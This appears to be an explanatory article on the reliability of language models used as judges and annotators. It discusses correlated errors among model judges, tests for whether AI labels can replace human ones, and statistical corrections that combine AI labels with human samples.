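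The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a shared error may reflect an interpretation that most people rejected. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

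Models can also make the same specific error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that those that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If most AI judges have learned the same popular but false story about the fall of Constantinople, their majority vote will favor it.

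*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on about 92% of answer pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies made little difference to the correlation.

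Wrong gold labels could explain part of the correlation between judges' errors. Suppose three judges are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors, but 4% of the gold labels are wrong. On the mislabeled pairs, all three will usually seem to be wrong together. Each judge will appear to be 91% accurate, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.40. Hossain and colleagues drew their pairs from RewardBench 2, where models supplied the gold labels for factual questions, so some of those labels are probably wrong. Kohli avoided them by using the original RewardBench and still found a correlation of 0.44.

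Adding judges that make different errors does not always make a panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, which doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's vote was right on 91.5% of pairs. The three leading models from different companies were right on 93.3%, although their effective number was only 1.4.

Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs, a researcher may treat the 1,000 votes as 1,000 separate observations. Hossain and colleagues tried this on one type of question with ten judges (five small models with two prompts each). In 28% of their samples, one set of answers was significantly better when they counted every vote separately, but not when they counted each pair once.

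### Repeating the same mistake

A judge that always gives the same verdict may still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average of nine human raters. The nine people agreed closely with each other, so noise in the human scores can't explain the low correlations. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average, and averaging more of its runs would not have corrected this.

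Both judges are old and weak, and so was the GPT-2 model that wrote the answers, but stronger judges in the Rwandan study showed the same pattern. When a judge model scored the same answers twice, its scores agreed with an average kappa of 0.90. Kappa was 0.53 between different judge models, 0.32 between clinicians, and 0.22 between a model and a clinician.

Repeating a question can show how much of a judge's verdict is random, but not whether the judge has learned something false. For example, a model that dates the fall of Constantinople to 1451 instead of 1453 on every run gets a perfect consistency score.

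### When disagreement is useful

Disagreement among models is good evidence that a label needs checking, though agreement is weak evidence that it is right. In Kohli's experiment, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so the split votes contained about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. A researcher who checked every split vote would find nine tenths of the errors, but would have to review two thirds of the data and would still miss the 29 pairs on which all nine judges gave the same wrong label. If the judges' errors were independent, all nine would almost never be wrong on the same pair.

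Ryu and colleagues used unanimity to choose training data. They had GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 compare grammar corrections, and kept only the pairs on which all three chose the same one. To check this filter, four people judged 50 unanimous pairs and 50 split ones:

| | Unanimous pairs | Split pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of the four people chose the same correction | 31 of 50 (62.0%) | 19 of 50 (38.0%) |
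| The models' choice matched that human consensus | 24 of 31 (77.4%) | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

The gap between 77.4% and 57.9% could easily be due to chance, because it rests on few pairs. The difference in how often people reached a consensus is better supported. The models seem to split on comparisons that people also find hard, as they did on political texts labeled by subject experts. On a separate collection of human preferences, unanimous labels were right 83.1% of the time, compared with 79.0% for simple-majority labels.

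Keeping only unanimous labels discards pairs that are often the most useful for training a reward model. *Beyond Similarity* shows how many correct links such a filter can discard. Twelve models searched the *Book of Han*, a classical Chinese history, for passages that borrow from the *Analects* of Confucius, and experts checked the 3,489 links the models proposed. The experts accepted 88.5% of the links that two or more models had found and 65.1% of the links that only one had found.

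But 68% of the links came from a single model, and discarding them would have thrown away about 1,540 of the 2,533 valid links. Some of these were probably near-duplicates, because the study counted two links as different if their boundaries differed by even one character. It makes more sense to send such links to an expert than to delete them. Even the experts had very different standards, though. One accepted 55% of the links and another accepted 99%, and a third settled the disputes.

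### How the choice of model changes research findings

Disagreement between models can also show that a research finding depends on which model did the labeling. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that leading models with similar scores on a standard test still gave different answers to 16% to 38% of its questions. Models can disagree this often and still share errors. If two models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, they would differ on at least 42% of questions, so a lower rate means that their errors overlap. Even so, the models differ enough that one model's mistakes could affect a study in a way that another's don't.

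Yang and Wang simulated a trial of a new antibiotic in which a model reads patients' notes and labels who had a bad reaction. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on their scale. A labeler that was 85% accurate, with purely random errors, produced an estimate of 0.62. Another, 93.6% accurate, produced 0.37 because it missed a quarter of the reactions among patients on the new drug and almost none among the rest. A third, 93.8% accurate, mostly missed reactions in the other group and produced 1.43. The two more accurate labelers gave worse estimates because their errors depended on which drug the patient had taken.

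Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with eight models in place of the human labelers. In one, a trial of a reading program in American elementary schools, the program's effect was 0.44 when trained raters scored the children's essays and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when the models scored them. The model that matched the human scores best did not produce the largest effect, so agreement with people was a poor guide to which estimate to trust.

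The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. Human labels had shown that it does. Some of the eight models reproduced this result, but two reversed it. Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-120B, which produced opposite results, gave different labels to half of the news items.

A historian could have the same problem when using a model to label which chronicles blame the emperor for the loss of Constantinople. If the model misses blame more often in Greek chronicles than in Latin ones, the labels will show a difference between Greek and Latin writers that isn't in the texts.

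Yang and Wang recommend repeating important analyses with several models. This would have immediately exposed the problem in the Russian study. It would have helped less with the reading program, where all eight models produced positive estimates of the effect, but smaller ones than the human scores did. If the human scores were right, averaging the eight estimates would still have understated how much the program helped.

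## How can one test whether AI labels may replace human ones?

To test whether AI labels may replace human ones, researchers can have a judge model and several people label the same items, usually about 100. They then check whether the model agrees with the group about as well as its members do. If they have gold labels, they can compare the model's accuracy with that of the people. A model that fails may still be useful, because a small sample of human labels can correct the average of many AI labels.

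### Why a high agreement rate is not enough

A model that agrees with people on nearly every item can still be a poor replacement for them, because it may miss most of the wrong labels. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, where one sentence is supposed to be grammatical and the other not. Researchers often have people check such pairs for wrong labels. Models matched the human majority on about 94% to 95% of pairs, but they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while a single person caught 47%.

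A correlation can mislead in a similar way. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge model pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. A preference label records only which answer to a prompt is better, while the correlation also depends on differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from almost any model and others get bad ones, so a judge that gives the first group higher scores will have a respectable correlation even if it can barely tell the four answers to each prompt apart.

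It is also unclear how high an agreement rate would be enough. People sometimes disagree with the majority of their own group, so AI labels should not be required to match it perfectly, but researchers have not agreed on a lower threshold. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison against people who labeled the same items.

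### The Alternative Annotator Test

The test needs at least three human raters, and it works like this:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the omitted person. Whichever of the two has the higher share fits the group better on that item. A tie counts for both.
3. Find the percentage of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the percentage on which the person did at least as well as the model. Subtract a margin from the person's percentage, because the model is cheaper, and test whether the model's percentage is significantly higher than what remains.
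4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for having run several tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for trained workers and students, and 20 for experts.

Suppose three history students, Anna, Ben and Clara, and an AI model each judge the same 100 pairs of answers. For the pair about the fall of Constantinople, Anna, Ben and the model choose the sentence with the correct year, and Clara chooses the paragraph about the cannon. With Clara left out, the model matches both remaining students and Clara matches neither, so the model fits their choices better. With Anna left out, Anna and the model each match Ben but not Clara, so they tie.

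When there are only two possible labels, the model beats a student only if that student disagrees with both of the others and the model sides with the others. A student beats the model only if all three students agree and the model doesn't. Suppose that happens on 10 of the 100 pairs:

| Student left out | Model fits better | Student fits better | Tie | p-value, 15-point margin | p-value, 10-point margin |
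|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 10 | 86 | 0.009 | 0.14 |
| Ben | 6 | 10 | 84 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| Clara | 12 | 10 | 78 | 0.0002 | 0.006 |

The model did better than Anna on 4% of pairs, she did better on 10%, and they tied on the other 86%. The model therefore did at least as well as Anna on 90% of pairs, and she did at least as well as the model on 96%. With a 15-point margin, the model's share only has to be above 81%.

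The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable if the model were no better than the margin requires. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction makes the cut-offs stricter than the usual 0.05. With three tests, all three wins count if the largest p-value is at most 0.027. Otherwise, two count if the second largest is at most 0.018, or one if the smallest is at most 0.009.

With a 15-point margin, the model wins against all three students and passes. With a 10-point margin, it wins only against Clara and fails. The labels are identical in both cases, so the result depends on whether the researchers treat the students as trained raters or as a crowd. They should therefore choose the margin before they see the results.

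Calderon and colleagues also average the model's percentages over all the raters, which gives 90% here. They interpret this as the probability that the model's label is as good as or better than a random rater's. The average is useful for comparing judge models. However, most of the 90% comes from ties, and Anna and Ben both scored above 90% on the same measure.

### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With plain prompts, the results were:

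| Task | Human raters | Margin (points) | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 10 | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 trained raters | 15 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 trained raters | 15 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 trained raters | 15 | 2 of 4 |
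| Relations between words | 8 crowdworkers | 10 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support from chatbots | 4 experts | 20 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 10 | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 20 | 0 of 6 |
| Comparison of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 20 | 0 of 6 |

With four worked examples in the prompt, two models also passed on summaries. MT-Bench was then the only dataset on which no model passed. It was also the only dataset of pairwise comparisons, which makes it the closest to preference labels. GPT-4o failed even though it matched the experts' majority on 68% of MT-Bench items and the experts agreed with one another on 66%. Comparing these rates alone would have suggested that GPT-4o could replace the experts. But each pair of responses had labels from only about two experts on average, so leaving one out often left a single expert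 to compare with. The failure may therefore partly reflect too little data.

A poor judge can pass the test when one label dominates, as happened with the summaries. Experts scored each summary on four qualities, including consistency with the source article, and gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Most of the models gave it about 30% of the time. Mistral 7B, one of the weakest, gave it about as often as the experts did and was the only model to pass on consistency. Its scores for the summaries as a whole correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.12). A judge that called nearly every historical claim accurate could pass in the same way. Calderon and colleagues therefore offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

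They also recommend testing each quality separately. All the models they tried on skin lesions passed the test for features involving color but struggled with shape. For historical answers, a judge that passes a test on dates would need a separate test on causes.

*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) applied the test to factual questions, some of which contained a false assumption ("Why did Constantinople fall in 1451?" would be one, since the city fell in 1453). The judge model passed the test on 74 ordinary questions and on 72 with false assumptions. This result supports replacing the three human raters, who were graduate students in language technology, but it doesn't show that the model could replace historians.

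### Human-written and model-written answers

An AI judge that passes a test on answers written by people may still fail on answers written by models. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini grade answers to German law exams using a reference solution and detailed criteria. They selected 45 answers, 15 written by models. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each answer without knowing who had written it. The person who had set the question also graded each answer, but not blind, and knew the intended solution.

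Nagl and colleagues used a version of the test designed for a single expert. It takes the question-setter's grade as correct and compares how close the judge and each reviewer come to it. On human-written answers, the judge won against three of the five reviewers, a winning rate of 0.60, and passed. On model-written answers, it won against none. (Nagl and colleagues describe the 20-point margin they used here as stricter, but a larger margin makes the test easier to pass.)

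Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 answers, fewer than the 50 to 100 that Calderon and colleagues recommend. When Nagl and colleagues compared the judge with the other reviewers instead of the question-setter, its winning rate on human-written answers was again 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.95. Its rate of zero on model-written answers could easily be due to having too few answers to detect a win.

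Other evidence suggests some of the drop is real. The judge's grades correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76 on human-written answers and 0.64 on model-written ones. Winning rates also fell for all six judge models that Nagl and colleagues tried. Preference labels nearly always concern model-written answers, so a developer should test the judge on those, even if human-written exams with expert grades are easier to find.

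### When raters share few items

In large projects, each rater often labels only a few of the items. This would be normal for history, where a specialist on Byzantium might label 20 comparisons and a specialist on Song China another 20. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) designed a test for whether AI labels can replace human ones in this situation. It needs at least three human labels per item but doesn't use information about who gave them.

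A computer draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. It does this 300 times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.40, disagreement starts at 0.60 and must stay below 0.66, so alpha must stay above 0.34.

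To find out how many items the test needs, Omar and colleagues simulated raters whose accuracy they knew. The test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the people with 100 items, and 98% with 200. In either case it accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate models, so the main risk of using few items is rejecting a good model. Having each simulated person label only a few items made no material difference.

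They then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. With a standard prompt asking for reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, and with the best prompt for each model they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of its 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of its 17. Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on sentiment in restaurant reviews and none on judging persuasion. Models that passed with 300 items would typically have passed with about 110.

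The test is unreliable when people hardly agree. The margin grows with human disagreement, and random labels began to pass in the simulations when alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had a lower alpha, so for many collections of preference labels, passing the test would be weak evidence that AI labels can replace human ones.

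### What these tests cannot detect

Replacement tests measure how closely a model's labels match those of the chosen people, so a model can pass by sharing their mistakes or fail by avoiding them. In the example with Anna, Ben and Clara, the students all disagreed with the model on 10 pairs. If they had chosen the wrong date each time and the model had chosen the right one, those 10 pairs would still have counted against the model. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge by their measure always gives the majority's label, so such a judge would be exactly as accurate as the majority.

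The choice of raters therefore matters as much as the statistics. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could get a model to pass the test by comparing it with careless raters, and they recommend using experts and always reporting how well the raters agree. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) adds that the raters should suit the kind of judgment the labels are meant to represent. For example, a model that can replace ordinary readers in choosing the clearer account of 1453 may not be able to replace historians in choosing the more accurate one.

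Low human agreement also makes a model look better by comparison. Nakamura and colleagues examined the half of their 14 political science studies where the students agreed least. Alpha was 0.28 among the students, and between 0.29 and 0.44 when each model except the oldest was compared with them. The models' slightly higher figures are weak evidence of good labels, because the students' labels were so inconsistent.

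Some of that inconsistency may be legitimate. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that criteria often allow more than one reasonable rating, but researchers usually combine the human ratings into a single gold label. A model that gives a reasonable minority rating is then counted as wrong.

### When a gold label exists

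If a source settles the matter or the researchers planted the errors themselves, they should compare accuracy directly. Suppose a model and a person judge the same 200 pairs:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 130 | 35 |
| Model wrong | 20 | 15 |

The model is right on 82.5% of the 200 pairs and the person on 75%. The difference comes from the 55 pairs on which only one of them was right. A 95% interval for the 7.5-point lead runs from about 0.3 to 14.7 points, so even 200 pairs are barely enough to show that the model is better than this one person. Calderon and colleagues recommend dropping the margin when the aim is to show that a model outperforms people. If the aim is only to replace them at lower cost, a small margin is reasonable.

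Gold labels can also show whether a replacement test picks out accurate models. Omar and colleagues checked this on photographs of everyday things, which the average person labeled with 94% accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but people rarely mislabel such photographs. If the question is about an obscure siege, most raters may believe the same wrong story, and the test could easily favor the less accurate model.

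### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

Researchers who only need an average, such as how often one chatbot beats another, don't have to choose between human and AI labels. They can collect AI labels for everything and human labels for a random sample, and then use the sample to measure the judge's bias:

corrected average = AI average on all items + average of (human label − AI label) on the sample

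Suppose an AI judge compares two chatbots' answers to 10,000 historical questions and prefers chatbot A's answer in 62% of cases. People then label a random 400 of these comparisons. On those 400, the judge prefers A in 61% and the people in 55%, so the judge's rate is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 56%.

The correction removes the judge's average bias, but the result may be barely more precise than the human sample alone. If the judge and the people gave different labels on 22% of the 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 4.6 points, compared with 4.9 for the 400 human labels alone. The judge's individual errors make the measured gap uncertain, and 10,000 AI labels can't reduce that uncertainty.

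Giving the AI labels less weight helps:

corrected average = human average on the sample + w × (AI average on all items − AI average on the sample)

When w is 1, this is the same formula as before. In this example the best value of w is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 55.6% with a margin of error of 4.1 points. Without a judge, the researchers would need about 570 human labels to be that precise. At 78% agreement, a typical rate for preference labels, the judge therefore saves them about 170 human labels.

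The number of human labels saved depends on the squared correlation between human and AI labels, which is about 0.31 here. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge if this figure is below 0.2. At 0.2, 400 human labels combined with unlimited AI labels would give an estimate only as precise as one from 500 human labels alone. The paper also advises choosing the human-labeled items at random and improving the judge's prompt on separate data. A prompt tuned on the same 400 comparisons would fit them unusually well, so the measured bias would be too small.

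Collecting more AI labels does not remove the need for the correction. Han and Kim found that, among the 23 pairs of chatbots for which Chatbot Arena visitors had a clear favorite, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed to identify the favorite reliably in six and Claude Opus 5.5 in eight, at every sample size tested. In those pairs, the models' verdicts mostly favored the wrong chatbot or were too evenly split.

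*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction for a judge's errors may not work equally well for every model being judged. If a judge overrates one model's accuracy by 6 points and another's by 1, using the same correction for both leaves a 5-point error in the measured difference between them. Researchers can avoid this by collecting a separate sample of human labels for each model.

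The correction also treats the human labels as true, so it passes on any mistakes in them. It fixes the average without showing which labels are wrong, so it doesn't produce a cleaner set of labels for training a reward model.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that when an AI judge is no better than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

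A simple example shows why the saving in human labels is limited. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 80 of the 100 answers correctly. In the best case, all 20 of the judge's mistakes are rejections of correct answers. The squared correlation between the judge's grades and the truth is then 0.375, so researchers still need 62.5% as many human labels as they would without a judge. In the worst case, the judge accepts all 20 wrong answers. It then marks every answer as correct, so its grades are useless for the correction. If the model and the judge are both more accurate, the best possible saving gets closer to half but never exceeds it.

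Developers often face this limit because they want to evaluate their newest model and may have no better judge. A reference answer can help by making the judge more accurate than the model being tested.

### Sending selected comparisons to people

When the aim is to improve individual labels, human review is most useful on the items that the judge is most likely to have wrong. Disagreement among models can help identify these items. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues instead trained a model to predict which comparisons would benefit most from a human label, and left the rest to AI. A reward model trained on the resulting mixture did better than one trained only on human labels or only on AI labels.

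*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) suggests how much time this can save. A panel of models checked 500 English translations of passages in Pali, an ancient Indian language, and the study's author labeled the same 500. The panel reported major errors in 117 passages, including 85 of the 91 where the author found one. A random 117 passages would be expected to include about 21 of them. The advantage was smaller when minor errors were also counted. The panel flagged 287 passages, which contained 185 of the 190 errors the author found, while a random 287 would have contained about 109. These figures depend on one person's labels, and the line between a minor error and a valid translation is partly a matter of opinion.

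Researchers can't use the selected items to estimate how often the labels are wrong overall. The author found some error in 111 of the 117 passages (95%) with a reported major error, but in only 38% of the full set. A project that sends difficult comparisons to people therefore also needs them to check a random sample, including comparisons on which all the models agreed.
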